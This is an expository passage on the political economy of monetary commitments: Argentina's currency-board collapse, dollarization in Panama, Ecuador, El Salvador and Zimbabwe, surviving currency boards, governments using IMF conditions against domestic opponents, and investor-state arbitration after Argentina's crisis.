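Fear of this cost had delayed the decision for years. The evaluators identify early 1994 and 1996 to 1997 as better times to leave. In the second period, interest rates on peso loans were less than 2 percentage points above those on dollar loans, which suggests that markets did not expect a large devaluation. But governments usually have little reason to leave when leaving would do little economic damage. At the time, the economy was growing, voters remembered hyperinflation, and Menem's prestige depended on the peg.

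In August 1999, when IMF staff first thoroughly examined an exit from the regime, they told management that it "would be extremely difficult, if not chaotic". Almost 90 percent of the public debt was in foreign currency. At the end of 2000 the debt stood at 51 percent of GDP. If the dollar had cost 1.50 pesos instead of one, and GDP in pesos had stayed the same, the debt would have been 74 percent of GDP. At the late 2002 rate of 3.40 pesos, it would have been about 160 percent. Households and firms with dollar loans and peso incomes would also have seen their debts grow relative to their incomes.

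In the earlier worked example of a rule with an exit, the exit cost was a fixed number. Argentina's grew with every dollar loan that people took out because they trusted the peg, so the regime's success made ending it more dangerous. Delay raised the cost further. During 2001 the central bank's reserves fell from $25.1 billion to $14.6 billion despite the IMF's loans, the government pushed more of its debt onto the banks, and Argentina's debt to the IMF grew while its output fell. At each decision, holding on for another few months looked cheaper than leaving at once. Argentina had made the exit cost too high to leave in ordinary times, so it ended up leaving during a severe crisis.

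### What caused the collapse

Economists have blamed the crisis on the peg, the budget, foreign shocks and the IMF. Because all four were present together, we cannot tell from Argentina's history alone what would have happened if one of them had been different. But the sequence of events and comparison with other countries rule out the simplest versions of these explanations.

Argentina stood out from the comparison group for its external debt, which was more than four times its yearly exports, against a group average of 1.7 times. Those who blame the peg itself can point to Argentina's small foreign trade, most of it with countries outside the dollar area, and to the three years in which deflation failed to make its exports cheaper. However, the United States accounted for no larger a share of Hong Kong's trade than of Argentina's, and Hong Kong kept its peg. Michael Mussa, the IMF's former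 chief economist, put most weight on weak budgets. But Argentina's deficits averaged 2.5 percent of GDP between 1992 and 2001, while Lithuania, which also had a currency-board arrangement, averaged 3.6 percent between 1995 and 2003 and kept its peg.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concludes that Argentina's budget was inconsistent with the peg, which made both more fragile. It suggests that if Argentina had run surpluses in the 1990s, it could have borrowed its way through the recession until conditions improved. This is plausible, since the dollar began a long fall in 2002 and farm export prices recovered soon afterwards. But it assumes that politicians who had overspent in good years would have accepted surpluses for the sake of a rule that seemed to be working.

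The case against the IMF is strongest for 2001, when it kept lending after its own staff had stopped expecting success. Lavagna called the IMF's support for the regime reckless and partly blamed it for the markets' willingness to lend. Argentina was then in a long dispute with the IMF and had reason to shift some of the blame, but the evaluators agreed that the money would have been better spent on easing the exit from the regime. They also think the IMF should have refused the 1998 programme, but cannot say whether refusing would have changed much, since private investors were still willing to lend.

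Steve Hanke, an economist at Johns Hopkins University who had promoted a strict currency board for Argentina, objects to calling the regime a currency board. An orthodox board holds only foreign assets, does not lend and has no monetary policy. Argentina kept a central bank that could hold its own government's bonds, lend to commercial banks and vary their reserve requirements. In Hanke's view, this discretion allowed doubts about the peg, and Cavallo's changes in 2001 turned doubt into panic. He recommended replacing the peso with the dollar.

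Hanke is right about the law, and the events of 2001 support part of his argument, since nearly every emergency measure used or enlarged the discretion that a strict board would have lacked. But depositors were already withdrawing their money faster in March, after López Murphy's budget cuts failed and before Cavallo had changed the peg. A stricter backing rule would not have protected them, because even an orthodox board backs only the monetary base, and Argentines held about $75 billion in bank deposits at the start of 2001, three times the central bank's reserves. In the attack models, a board that keeps domestic credit constant is safe from currency traders, but those models leave out the banks. Full dollarization would have left the government with no peso to devalue, but the banks would still have owed $75 billion, much of it backed by loans to the government.

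## Dollarization and the currency boards that survived

Argentina's government could still devalue the peso, so Hanke proposed abolishing it. A few countries have abolished their own currencies, and others have kept currency boards through recessions as bad as Argentina's.

### What a country gives up with its currency

Maute (2002), in *Stabilization via Currency Board*, calls dollarization the currency board's closest relative. In Maute's view, the two have the same aims and impose the same discipline, and differ mainly in how hard they are to reverse.

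Dollarization also costs the government income. A currency board earns a profit, called seigniorage, because it invests its reserves in foreign bonds and pays no interest on the notes it issues. Hanke (2002), in *Currency Boards*, puts this profit at about 0.5 percent of GDP in Argentina and 1 percent in Estonia in 2000. In a dollarized country it goes to the US Federal Reserve. Moreno-Villalaz (1999), in *Lessons from the Monetary Experience of Panama*, argues that the loss is small because a country with no currency to defend can hold fewer reserves. He puts the saving for Panama at 5 percent of GDP. But reserves earn interest, so holding fewer saves only the difference between that interest and what the country pays to borrow.

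Losing a lender of last resort matters more in a crisis. A central bank can create money to lend to a sound bank whose customers all want cash at once. A currency board can lend only the reserves it holds beyond the required backing. A dollarized country cannot create dollars at all, so someone must already hold the dollars to lend.

### Why a currency is hard to bring back

Suppose a dollarized government plans to convert every deposit into new pesos at one per dollar, and people expect a peso to be worth 50 cents soon afterwards. A depositor who leaves his money in the bank would lose $50 on every $100 if the conversion happened. If he would give up $1 per $100 to avoid the trouble and risk of holding cash, he will withdraw once he thinks the chance of a conversion is above 1 in 50. Banks keep only a fraction of deposits in cash, so they would run out long before most customers had their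 money.

A government that wanted to abandon the dollar would have to freeze deposits before announcing its plan. The plan is hard to keep secret if parliament must pass a currency law and a printer must deliver the notes. Even if it stayed secret, the government could not freeze or convert the dollars that people keep at home.

The law must also specify how many pesos settle a dollar wage, rent or loan. Argentina had to make that choice in 2002, even though its own notes were already in circulation, and its depositors and banks bore the cost. Foreign creditors can keep demanding dollars regardless of the law.

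Governments adopt the dollar partly because it raises their exit cost in this way. But Goldfajn and Olivares (2000) find in *Full Dollarization* that too high an exit cost can do more harm than good, as the earlier models of escape clauses also showed.

### Panama, where the issuer cut off the cash

Panama made the dollar legal tender in 1904, a year after it separated from Colombia with American help. It has no central bank. After riots over the Canal Zone in January 1964, foreign deposits in its banks fell by 30 percent in three months and local deposits by 12 percent, but the banks increased their lending by 6.6 percent. Moreno-Villalaz explains that the banks sold American bonds and brought in money from their head offices, which acted as lenders of last resort. Output still grew by 4.4 percent that year.

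Panama's inflation averaged 3 percent a year from 1961 to 1997, very low for Latin America, but its budget record was much worse. Moreno-Villalaz, who advised Panama's finance ministry, says that a government unable to print money faces a hard limit on spending. Goldfajn and Olivares reply that it can borrow instead. They count 13 IMF programmes in 25 years and put public debt at almost 100 percent of GDP in 1995. Panama could still default even though it had no currency to devalue, and in October 1998 it paid 7 percentage points more than the US Treasury on its dollar bonds, compared with 4.2 for Costa Rica, which had its own currency.

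Panama's worst crisis came from Washington. In February 1988 grand juries in Florida indicted its military ruler, General Manuel Noriega, for drug trafficking. President Eric Delvalle tried to dismiss Noriega and lost office, but the United States continued to recognize Delvalle. American courts then stopped banks from paying Noriega's government $35 million to $40 million that it held in the United States. Conahan (1989), in *GAO Review of Economic Sanctions Imposed Against Panama*, told Congress that this freeze led to the closure of Panama's banks.

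Panama's banknotes came by air from the Federal Reserve Bank in Miami, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Panama faces banking crisis*. The United States cut off the supply, and on 4 March the banking commission shut every bank, blaming a lack of dollar bills in a communique quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Panama Closes All Banks in Cash Shortage* (1988). The banks stayed shut for about nine weeks. When they reopened, most savers could withdraw no more than $50 a month. Panama's commerce minister estimated that $150 million was available to circulate, compared with $350 million normally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Crunched for Cash, Panamanians Try Barter, Coupons, Paycheck Deals*.

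Noriega's government paid its staff with cheques in assorted denominations, which people used as currency at face value even though the government refused to cash some of them. In *Economic Actions Against Panama* (1988), the U.S. National Intelligence Council judged that the cheques had averted a financial collapse, and warned that people would discount or refuse them if the government printed too many. It expected Noriega to survive because he was still paying his soldiers. He fell only when American troops invaded in December 1989.

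Output fell by 15.6 percent in 1988, but the country did not bring back a national currency. The freeze does not explain the whole fall, because strikes and capital flight had begun the year before. Employers and unions agreed on pay cuts that the labour code did not allow, and skilled builders' pay fell from $2.27 an hour to $1.70.

The episode exposes a risk that the credibility models leave out. Panama had kept its monetary promise, but the United States cut off its supply of dollars over an unrelated dispute. Arauz (2025), in *The political economy of Panama's dollarized interbank market*, considers this the only major financial crisis in the system's history. Panama still uses the dollar in 2026, though the rating agency Fitch downgraded the country below investment grade in 2024 because of weak public finances.

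### Presidents who opposed the dollar and kept it

Ecuador adopted the dollar in January 2000, during a banking collapse. The government had frozen deposits and defaulted on foreign bonds, and the sucre had lost about two-thirds of its value in a year. President Jamil Mahuad announced a rate of 25,000 sucres to the dollar and lost office within two weeks, but his successor went ahead with the plan. By 1999 Ecuadorians were already pricing durable goods in dollars and keeping dollar savings outside the banks, an interviewee recalls in Latinvex's *Ecuador Dollarization Turns 25*. Prices rose 91 percent in 2000 because the conversion rate had made Ecuador very cheap, but inflation had fallen below 10 percent by the end of 2002.

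Rafael Correa, an economist and long-standing critic of dollarization, was president of Ecuador from 2007 to 2017. He still called it a bad idea in 2014, according to Globeistan's *Examining the effects of dollarization on Ecuador*, but he never tried to repeal it. Paredes (2017), who favoured reopening the question, complained in *Ecuador* that the system had become "untouchable".

Correa's opponents worried about less open ways of leaving. Ecuador still had a central bank, which could not print dollars but could lend the government those that banks and public bodies had deposited with it, as it did from 2009. In December 2014 the bank also began to offer accounts that let people send dollar balances by mobile phone. Arauz, Garratt and Ramos (2021) write in *Dinero Electrónico* that the main purposes were to widen access to finance and reduce the need to distribute paper dollars. Arauz had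 been a minister under Correa. Critics feared that the bank would credit more electronic dollars than it had real ones, which would amount to creating a new currency.

The phone scheme never became large enough to test this fear. Balances peaked at about $11 million, in a country with more than $20 billion of bank deposits. Correa's successor, Lenín Moreno, announced that private banks would take over the scheme (CuencaHighLife, *Digital money system to go private in 2018*, 2017). The central bank's lending to the government was more serious. In *La Renta Básica Universal*, Avila, Gangotena and Romero (2020) thought that reforms in 2017 and 2018 had ended both the lending and the central bank's phone money, and criticized a basic income plan as a way of reviving them.

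Ecuador's reserves reached a record $13.28 billion in May 2026, up from $4.49 billion in January 2024, when talk of a default had raised doubts about dollarization (LatinNews, *Ecuador’s international reserves at record high*, 2026). Critics say much of the increase is borrowed, since Ecuador has drawn $6.6 billion from the IMF (The Rio Times, *Ecuador’s Dollar Reserves Hit an All-Time High*, 2026). The IMF (2026) lists safeguarding dollarization among the goals of its current programme, so Ecuador now relies on an outside enforcer, the IMF, to help it keep the dollar.

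El Salvador was not in a currency crisis when it adopted the dollar in January 2001. Inflation was low and the colón had stood at 8.75 to the dollar since 1993, but the government hoped the change would lower interest rates. The main left-wing party, the FMLN, opposed the change but kept the dollar when it held the presidency from 2009 to 2019.

In September 2021 El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, gave bitcoin the status of legal tender beside the dollar and required businesses to accept it. Prices, wages and accounts stayed in dollars, and most people stopped using the government's Chivo payment app after spending the $30 that came with it. In January 2025, as part of a deal for a $1.4 billion IMF loan, the legislature ended the payment of taxes in bitcoin and made acceptance voluntary, so the dollar is again the only money businesses have to take. By the end of the year the government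 was negotiating to sell Chivo.

### Zimbabwe's return to its own money

Zimbabwe shows that a country can abandon dollarization. It gave up its own dollar in early 2009, after one of the worst hyperinflations on record, and let people use the US dollar and other foreign currencies. Some years later the government began to cover its deficits by borrowing from the central bank, which credited banks with electronic dollars without holding real dollars to back them. In November 2016 the central bank also issued "bond notes", officially worth one US dollar each. Both the electronic dollars and the bond notes soon traded at a discount to US dollar cash.

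In February 2019 the government turned these balances and notes into a separate currency, at a starting rate of 2.5 to the US dollar. It also decreed that most existing domestic dollar debts were payable in the new currency, one for one. In January 2020, when a unit of that currency was worth roughly 6 US cents, the Supreme Court applied this rule to a debt of about $3.9 million. Creditors and savers bore much of the cost of leaving the dollar.

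Zimbabwe banned foreign money from ordinary domestic trade in June 2019 and let it back in nine months later. Annual inflation passed 800 percent in July 2020. In April 2024 the government introduced another currency, the ZiG, which it said was backed by gold and foreign reserves. That September, a single devaluation cut the ZiG's official value by 43 percent. People still did most of their business in US dollars that year, and the law lets them continue until 2030.

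Zimbabwe's government had already spent the real dollars when it changed the law, so it did not have to surprise its depositors. Correa's critics feared Ecuador would abandon the dollar the same way. Ecuador created far fewer unbacked dollars than Zimbabwe did, which is probably the main reason it kept the dollar.

### Hong Kong and the Baltic states

Hong Kong fixed its dollar at 7.80 to the US dollar in October 1983, after talks about its return to China set off a run on the currency. When investors sell Hong Kong dollars, the monetary authority buys them, which leaves banks with less cash and raises interest rates until the selling stops. Overnight rates briefly reached 280 percent in October 1997.

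In August 1998 speculators sold Hong Kong dollars and bet against local shares, expecting high interest rates to push share prices down. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority bought about $15 billion of shares, which no currency-board rule provides for, and the attack failed. Hanke blames Argentina's collapse on such discretion, but Hong Kong used it heavily and its currency board survived, backed by more than $90 billion of reserves. Consumer prices then fell for most of the next six years, and homes lost about two-thirds of their value. Voters could not remove the government during that time. In 2026 the exchange rate is still within the band of 7.75 to 7.85 per US dollar that the authority set in 2005.

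Estonia started its currency board in June 1992, at 8 kroons to the German mark. The annual inflation rates in Hanke's table imply that prices rose almost sixfold between 1992 and 2000 while the exchange rate stayed fixed. That would have ruined most exporters, but the kroon had started out extremely cheap, and Estonia's exports rose from 60 to 96 percent of GDP, compared with 11 percent in Argentina in 2000.

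Lithuania had run a currency board since 1994. Its board and Estonia's both came under strain in 2009, when output fell by about 15 percent in each country. Both governments cut public pay and kept the exchange rate. The Nordic banks that owned most of the local banks kept funding them, and the prospect of adopting the euro gave voters and lenders a reason to wait. Lithuania had failed to qualify in 2006 because its inflation was a tenth of a point over the limit. Estonia adopted the euro in 2011 and Lithuania in 2015.

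### Bulgaria and leaving by going deeper

Bulgaria took the longest to qualify for the euro. It entered the European exchange-rate mechanism, the compulsory waiting period, only in July 2020, and unilaterally promised to keep its currency board while it waited. Its inflation was too high to qualify at the 2024 assessment but low enough a year later.

On 1 January 2026 banks converted every lev account and loan into euros automatically and without a fee, according to BTA. Dollarized countries dread this legal operation, but Bulgaria carried it out overnight on a date that everyone had known for months. Nobody gained by withdrawing savings beforehand, because the euros were worth exactly as much as the leva they replaced and people trusted them at least as much. A government needs to convert accounts by surprise only when the new currency is likely to be worse than the old one.

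Bulgaria also gained something from its enforcer, the European Central Bank (ECB). Under the currency board, it followed the ECB's interest rates but had no say in them. The governor of Bulgaria's central bank now has a vote at the ECB, and Bulgarian banks can borrow from it. The ECB's *Bulgaria on the doorstep of the euro area* lists both among the benefits of joining the euro.

 

A survey in May 2025 found 50 percent of Bulgarians against adopting the euro and 43 percent in favour. President Rumen Radev had refused to call a referendum in 2022, saying the country's treaties already settled the matter, but he proposed one in May 2025. Parliament rejected it by 135 to 81 that December. To bring back the lev, Bulgaria would now face the problems of a dollarized country. It would have to write conversion laws, and depositors could move their euros abroad. Bulgaria, Estonia and Lithuania ended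 their currency boards, as Argentina did, but they kept their promise to holders of the currency in full.

### Testing the survivors against Argentina

The table compares recessions under four boards. Its figures are rounded.

| Board | Year | Fall in output (%) | Public debt (% of GDP) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 2001 | 4 | 62 | Abandoned in January 2002 |
| Hong Kong | 1998 | 6 | Close to 0 | Still in force |
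| Estonia | 2009 | 15 | 7 | Euro in 2011 |
| Lithuania | 2009 | 15 | 28 | Euro in 2015 |

Argentina differed from the countries whose currency boards survived in its debt rather than in the depth of its recession, though its recession had already lasted three years. Estonia hardly needed lenders and Hong Kong had savings, whereas Argentina had to persuade investors to lend to it every few months. The surviving boards seem to have lasted because their governments had the money to keep the promise. But debt cannot explain why the dollarized countries kept the dollar, since Panama did so despite owing far more than Argentina relative to its economy and defaulting on its foreign creditors in the late 1980s. In Panama, Ecuador and El Salvador, even governments that had broken other promises or disliked dollarization thought abandoning it would be worse than keeping it.

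Other likely explanations are weaker. Public support was strong in Argentina too, almost until its currency board ended. Foreign banks rescued Panama in 1964 and steadied the Baltic states in 2009, but they also held about half of Argentina's banking assets, and some parent companies abandoned their subsidiaries there. Argentina lacked the Baltic states' large export sectors and had no prospect of joining anything like the euro. Estonia had low debt, high exports, foreign banks that stayed and a date for joining the euro all at once, so we cannot tell from its success which of them mattered.

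The sample is also biased towards success. In an article from January 2002, the month Argentina abandoned its currency board, Hanke claimed that speculative attacks on currency-board money had always failed, and gave Argentina in 2001 as an example. Argentina's was only one of the thirteen boards he listed as then operating, but it covered 60 percent of the people living under them.

Hanke's table puts Argentina in the same "currency board–like" category as Estonia, Lithuania, Bulgaria and Hong Kong. He can argue that Argentina's failure does not count against orthodox boards because Argentina never had one, but then the best-known successes do not count in their favor either. The orthodox boards that remain on his list are those of Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, the Falklands, the Faroes and Gibraltar. *Policy Pre-Commitment and Institutional Design*, an OECD working paper that compares the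 rules of boards in eastern Europe, Asia and Argentina, calls the link between a board's operations and its credibility "far from obvious".

Many earlier currency boards are now forgotten. By Hanke's count, about seventy countries have had one, many of them British colonies. Central banks replaced most of these boards after the Second World War, often when the countries became independent and without any crisis. Liberia's reversal of dollarization, which Goldfajn and Olivares note, is also forgotten. Of the thirteen boards on the 2002 list, nine still operate in 2026, and of those only Hong Kong's and Bosnia's serve more than two million people.

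## Governments that invite IMF conditions to defeat domestic opponents

A president who adopts the dollar gives up a power he might later want to use himself, but one who signs an IMF programme may give up much less if he already favours the required reforms and only his opponents resist them. Several political scientists think that governments go to the IMF partly to overcome such opposition. If they are right, conditions that seem to be imposed from abroad are sometimes a way for one group of politicians to bind another, as Seip told Elster to expect.

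### Pressure that a leader welcomes

Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with foreign governments and, at the same time, with the parties, ministries and interest groups whose support they need at home. His main example is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to a budget stimulus worth 1 percent of its output. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt appeared reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favoured. His finance ministry, his coalition partner and the banks opposed it. American negotiators also sometimes invited foreign governments to press the United States harder to cut oil imports. Putnam argues that foreign pressure was necessary for these changes, but would have achieved nothing without a powerful minority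 inside each government that already wanted them.

Vreeland (2003), in *The IMF and Economic Development*, builds a theory of IMF programmes on this idea. A president can usually sign an IMF agreement alone, because the IMF deals with the finance minister and requires no ratification. Tax rises and privatizations, however, need the consent of veto players such as the legislature. Before the president signs, legislators who reject a tax rise keep the old tax. Afterwards, the same vote may also stop the loan, block talks with other creditors and frighten investors, losses that Vreeland calls rejection costs. The president faces what Vreeland calls sovereignty costs, because opponents can accuse him of selling out the country.

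In a simple version of his model, the two sides disagree only about a budget deficit of 100, which the president wants to eliminate and the legislature wants to leave alone. If rejecting the IMF would hurt legislators as much as a cut of 30, they will accept any cut up to 30. Without the IMF they would accept none. But the president has to approach the IMF before he knows how large a cut it will demand. If he thinks every figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely, there is a 30 percent chance that the IMF will settle for 30 or less, so the expected cut is 9. He should go ahead only if his sovereignty costs are lower than that. With rejection costs of 60, the expected cut is 36, so the strategy is much more attractive in a country that depends heavily on its creditors.

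Legislatures can obstruct this strategy by requiring a vote before the government signs an IMF agreement. In 2021 Argentina passed a law requiring such a vote, but in March 2025 President Javier Milei authorized a new programme by decree. A decree of this kind stands unless both chambers reject it, and the lower house approved this one by 129 votes to 108.

Some governments want the IMF mainly as a scapegoat, so that voters blame foreigners for an austerity budget. This does not require any legislator to change his vote. In Nigeria in 1983, officials serving President Shehu Shagari privately told the *Financial Times* that they wanted the IMF for its "alibis", while Shagari declared in public that it would not dictate to Nigeria. The IMF insisted on a devaluation that he did not want, and the army deposed him before the two sides could agree. A government cannot always get only the conditions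 it likes, and the public will not always believe the excuse. Vreeland suggests that the IMF may be less useful as a scapegoat to governments whose citizens already distrust them.

### Uruguay's unneeded loan

Vreeland's strongest case is Uruguay. Luis Alberto Lacalle won the presidency in November 1989 with 22 percent of the vote, under rules that combined primaries with the general election. He wanted to raise taxes, cut spending and sell state companies. His party held 40 percent of the seats in Congress, the unions called repeated general strikes, and members of his own party publicly criticized his policies.

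Less than two weeks into his term, Lacalle announced that he was preparing an IMF agreement, although Uruguay was not short of foreign currency. Its reserves covered 7.7 months of imports, twice the average for the rest of Latin America, and it had a balance-of-payments surplus, with more money entering the country than leaving it. In July 1990 he said the agreement was settled, but the two sides did not sign until December. Meanwhile he presented higher taxes and import duties as IMF requirements, and the budget moved from a deficit of 3 percent of GDP in 1989 to a small surplus in 1990. Uruguay drew less than a tenth of the $137 million that the IMF made available.

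Vreeland concludes that Lacalle signed purely for the conditions. That is probably too strong, because the IMF's approval was worth much more than its loan. In the first half of 1991 the IMF held up $865 million from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, which Uruguay meant to use to buy back its foreign debt. Vreeland treats the delay as pressure on Congress to pass Lacalle's taxes, but the money was also a reason to have an agreement.

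Lacalle's method worked better on Congress than on the public. Congress approved the sale of the state telephone company, but opponents forced a referendum, and about 70 percent of voters chose to repeal the law. Unlike a legislator whose vote might end an IMF programme, a single voter can ignore creditors. Lacalle also failed four times to pass a serious pension reform, and his party narrowly lost the presidency in 1994.

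### Who wanted the agreement?

Uruguay may be unusual, so Vreeland also looked for the pattern in 1,024 yearly observations of 79 countries between 1971 and 1990. The difficulty is that outsiders see only whether an agreement exists. If there is none, they cannot tell whether the government or the IMF was unwilling. Vreeland therefore models each signature as the product of two hidden decisions:

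P(agreement) = P(government wants it) × P(IMF wants it)

A 20 percent chance of an agreement could mean that the government is 50 percent likely to want one and the IMF 40 percent, or that the figures are 25 and 80. Vreeland can distinguish these cases only by including at least one variable that affects only one side's decision. He uses the absolute size of a country's balance-of-payments deficit, assuming that the IMF cares about it because a large deficit can disturb the world economy, while a government cares about the deficit relative to the size of its own economy. He estimates the decision to sign an agreement separately from the decision to continue one.

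Vreeland first found that governments were more likely to want an agreement when reserves were low, the budget deficit and debt payments were high, and investment was weak. When he allowed reserves and the budget to influence both the government and the IMF, low reserves affected only the IMF's willingness to sign, and a large budget deficit affected only the government's. He takes this as evidence that governments were looking for help with unpopular budget cuts. Governments facing more veto players were also more eager to sign, as his theory predicts, but this result did not hold once he controlled for elections and past programmes.

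The budget result also has a simpler explanation, which is that a government with a large deficit may have run out of people willing to lend to it. The model cannot distinguish this from a desire for discipline. Vreeland's own data suggest that money mattered a great deal. Countries under programmes held reserves worth 2.1 months of imports on average, compared with 5.9 months for countries that had never had a programme. In an earlier paper, Przeworski and Vreeland (2000) found that governments sign under the pressure of a reserves crisis but also use the IMF as political cover.

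A financial motive better explains Argentina's $20 billion programme of April 2025. Milei had already turned the budget deficit into a surplus in 2024, so he hardly needed the IMF's help to cut spending. He needed dollars, and the first $12 billion allowed him to relax controls on buying foreign currency.

### Italy's external constraint

Italian officials used European commitments much as Lacalle used the IMF, a strategy known as *vincolo esterno*, or external constraint. In *Italy and EMU as a 'Vincolo Esterno'* (1996), Dyson and Featherstone found that a small group of technocrats largely determined Italy's position in the Maastricht negotiations over monetary union, with limited involvement from ministers. The group wanted to keep Italy at the centre of European integration and reduce Germany's monetary dominance, but its members also believed that Italy needed economic discipline from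 outside. According to Notermans and Piattoni, in *Two Decades of Italian Euro-Membership*, the elite thought the country ungovernable, while many voters supported Europe because they distrusted the elite.

Italy carried out many of the reforms that the technocrats had hoped for. Baccaro and D'Antoni (2022), in *Tying Your Hands and Getting Stuck?*, report that from 1992 it liberalized its economy more intensively than Germany or France. But average annual growth fell from 2.4 percent in the 1980s to 0.1 percent between 2000 and 2009. To judge whether the constraint was responsible, they ask how much of Italy's history would have to change for its economy to grow with the constraint, or to stagnate equally without it. They conclude that Italy could probably have done better under the constraint with different management, but would likely have stagnated less without it. For two of their three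 policy areas, they compare the euro years with 1993 to 1996, when Italy was outside the exchange-rate mechanism. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, partly because Chinese competition was much weaker then.

The external constraint also fails when parliament can vote on the commitment itself. In December 2023 Italy's lower house refused to ratify a reform of the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund. Zaccaroni writes that the constraint had long helped governments with weak majorities carry out EU economic policy, and thinks it also helps explain this refusal. A president can usually make an IMF agreement without such a vote.

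### How tightly the IMF binds

Legislators will give way only if they expect the IMF to punish a breach. Susan Schadler, whose work Vreeland cites, found that the IMF restricted access to its loans 35 times in a sample of 59 agreements from 1988 to 1992, which also implies that governments often missed conditions. Other research that Vreeland cites found that investors add to the penalty by withdrawing when a programme fails, though they do not reward a country for keeping to one.

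Breen studied IMF agreements from 1997 to 2006 and argues that the fund's powerful shareholders support fewer binding conditions when suspending a loan would put those shareholders at financial risk. Binding conditions are the ones a country must meet to keep drawing on the loan. A legislator in such a country can reject a tax rise with less fear of losing the loan. Argentina's politicians would have learned this from the repeated waivers their country received before 2001.

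Repeat borrowing also suggests that the IMF's hold over governments is weak. The standard IMF programme is meant to last 12 to 18 months, yet between 1952 and 1962 Bolivia spent seven years in a row under such programmes, and Peru nine. Argentina's 2025 programme is, by the usual count, its twenty-third. William Easterly examined the 20 countries that received the most adjustment loans, which carried conditions for policy reform, between 1980 and 1999. None of them both grew reasonably well and contained all its policy distortions.

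Lacalle signed another IMF agreement in July 1992 and left almost 70 percent of the money undrawn. A reformer might return to the IMF because its conditions were useful the first time, but Lacalle would have had less need of another programme if the earlier ones had locked in his reforms.

### Growth, wages and who gains

In Vreeland's sample, countries grew by 2.04 percent a year under IMF programmes and by 4.39 percent otherwise. This is weak evidence of the programmes' effect, because countries often go to the IMF when their economies are already in trouble. The difference disappeared once he controlled for observable conditions. He then used his model of the signing decisions to estimate the influence of traits that researchers cannot observe, such as political will or public trust in the government. Countries that stayed in programmes tended to have hidden advantages, which had made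 the programmes look better than they were. After this correction, a programme lowered growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which would leave output about 7 percent lower after five years.

Przeworski and Vreeland found that countries grew faster once they left IMF programs, but no faster than if they had never joined. *Adverse selection and growth under IMF programs*, by Bas and Stone, uses a model in which the government and the IMF anticipate each other's choices. It instead attributes the poor growth to adverse selection, meaning that the countries with the worst prospects are the keenest to sign. The two teams disagree about whether the traits of a typical borrower that nobody can observe directly are good or bad for growth.

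Even if the programmes reduce growth, a government might sign because its own supporters gain. Vreeland finds that programmes reduce the share of manufacturing income that goes to workers. In Uruguay in 1990, total manufacturing income fell by 1.5 percent and the workers' share dropped from 25.8 to 23.1 percent, so owners' income rose by 2 percent. The agreement took effect only that December, so these figures can reflect at most the measures that Lacalle had already introduced in the IMF's name.

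### Kenya's tax revolt

Presidents seem to expect voters to punish them for signing, since governments in Vreeland's data were more likely to enter a programme in the year after an election. Protests can also threaten a government under an IMF programme, as they did in Kenya in June 2024. Parliament, controlled by allies of President William Ruto, voted by 195 to 106 for a finance bill meant to raise about $2.7 billion in new taxes and help Kenya meet the targets of an IMF programme dating from 2021. Protesters broke into the parliament building the same day and police opened fire. The next day, Ruto refused to sign the bill. Kenya's national human rights commission had counted 39 deaths by 1 July. Some placards attacked the IMF, but the crowds also demanded that Ruto resign, so the IMF's involvement had not shielded him.

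Kenya then incurred some of the rejection costs in Vreeland's theory. Moody's downgraded its debt within two weeks, and the IMF did not release its next payment, of $606 million, until the end of October. Parliament revived some of the taxes in December. In March 2025 Kenya and the IMF abandoned the programme's last review, so Kenya gave up the remaining money, and the government asked for a new programme. The losses were not large enough to make Ruto, whose next election is due in August 2027, reintroduce the whole bill.

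## Investor-state arbitration after Argentina's crisis

Kenya could give up the rest of its IMF loan and ask for a new one, but a government that breaks an investment treaty has less say in what happens next. A foreign investor decides whether to sue, and arbitrators outside the country decide what the government owes. In *Sacrificing Sovereignty by Chance*, Poulsen (2011) counted 270 claims against developing countries by 2009 under bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. Argentina faced 51 of them, most arising from its emergency measures of 2002.

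### How a treaty lets an investor sue a state

A typical investment treaty promises foreign investors fair and equitable treatment and compensation for expropriation. Expropriation can include measures that destroy most of an investment's value but leave the owner in possession. The government also agrees in advance to settle disputes by arbitration. A state can give this consent in a contract with the investor, a domestic investment law or a treaty (ICSID, 2026). Consent in a treaty is a standing offer to every investor from the partner country. An investor usually accepts the offer by filing a request for arbitration, and after that neither side can withdraw its consent alone.

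Three arbitrators usually hear the case. Each party normally chooses one, and the parties or ICSID choose the president. The arbitrators decide whether they have jurisdiction, whether the state broke the treaty and how much it owes. They rarely order a government to restore an old law, and other countries must enforce only the part of an award that orders payment.

Under customary international law, foreigners had to try the host country's courts before they could bring an international claim. ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) explains that the ICSID convention reversed this rule, so investors can skip the local courts unless the state requires them to go there first. Only 3 of the 220 bilateral treaties concluded in the 1980s included this requirement, and only 5 of the 409 concluded between 1990 and 1997.

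National courts have almost no role after an award either. *Honduras ICSID Denunciation and Implications for Foreign Investors* (2024), a guide by White & Case, a law firm that represents several investors against Honduras, explains that the losing side can only ask a new ICSID committee to annul the award. There are five grounds for annulment, such as corruption of an arbitrator or a tribunal manifestly exceeding its powers, but a mistake about the law is not one of them. Every member state must then treat the award as a final judgment of its own courts. Under other arbitration rules, courts in the country that hosts the proceedings can set an award aside, and courts elsewhere can refuse to enforce it, though only on narrow grounds. An investor with an ICSID award may still have to find state assets that a court will let them seize.

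### What governments thought they were signing

Once a foreign company has built a power station, the government has a reason to break the promises that attracted it. Investment treaties address this time-inconsistency problem by letting foreign arbitrators enforce those promises, which should make investors more willing to build. Elkins, Guzman and Simmons argue in *Competing for Capital* that the treaties spread because potential host countries, typically developing ones, were competing for foreign investment. Their account assumes that governments knew roughly what they were offering.

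Poulsen came to doubt this after hearing about Pakistan. In October 2001 the country's law secretary received a letter from ICSID about a claim for more than $110 million by SGS, a Swiss company whose contract Pakistan had cancelled. The secretary telephoned the attorney general, Makhdoom Ali Khan. Khan was a leading expert on public international law, but he did not know what ICSID was and looked it up on Google. He could find no file on the negotiation of the Swiss treaty and no sign that parliament had discussed it. Officials had treated such treaties as something to sign when a foreign delegation visited.

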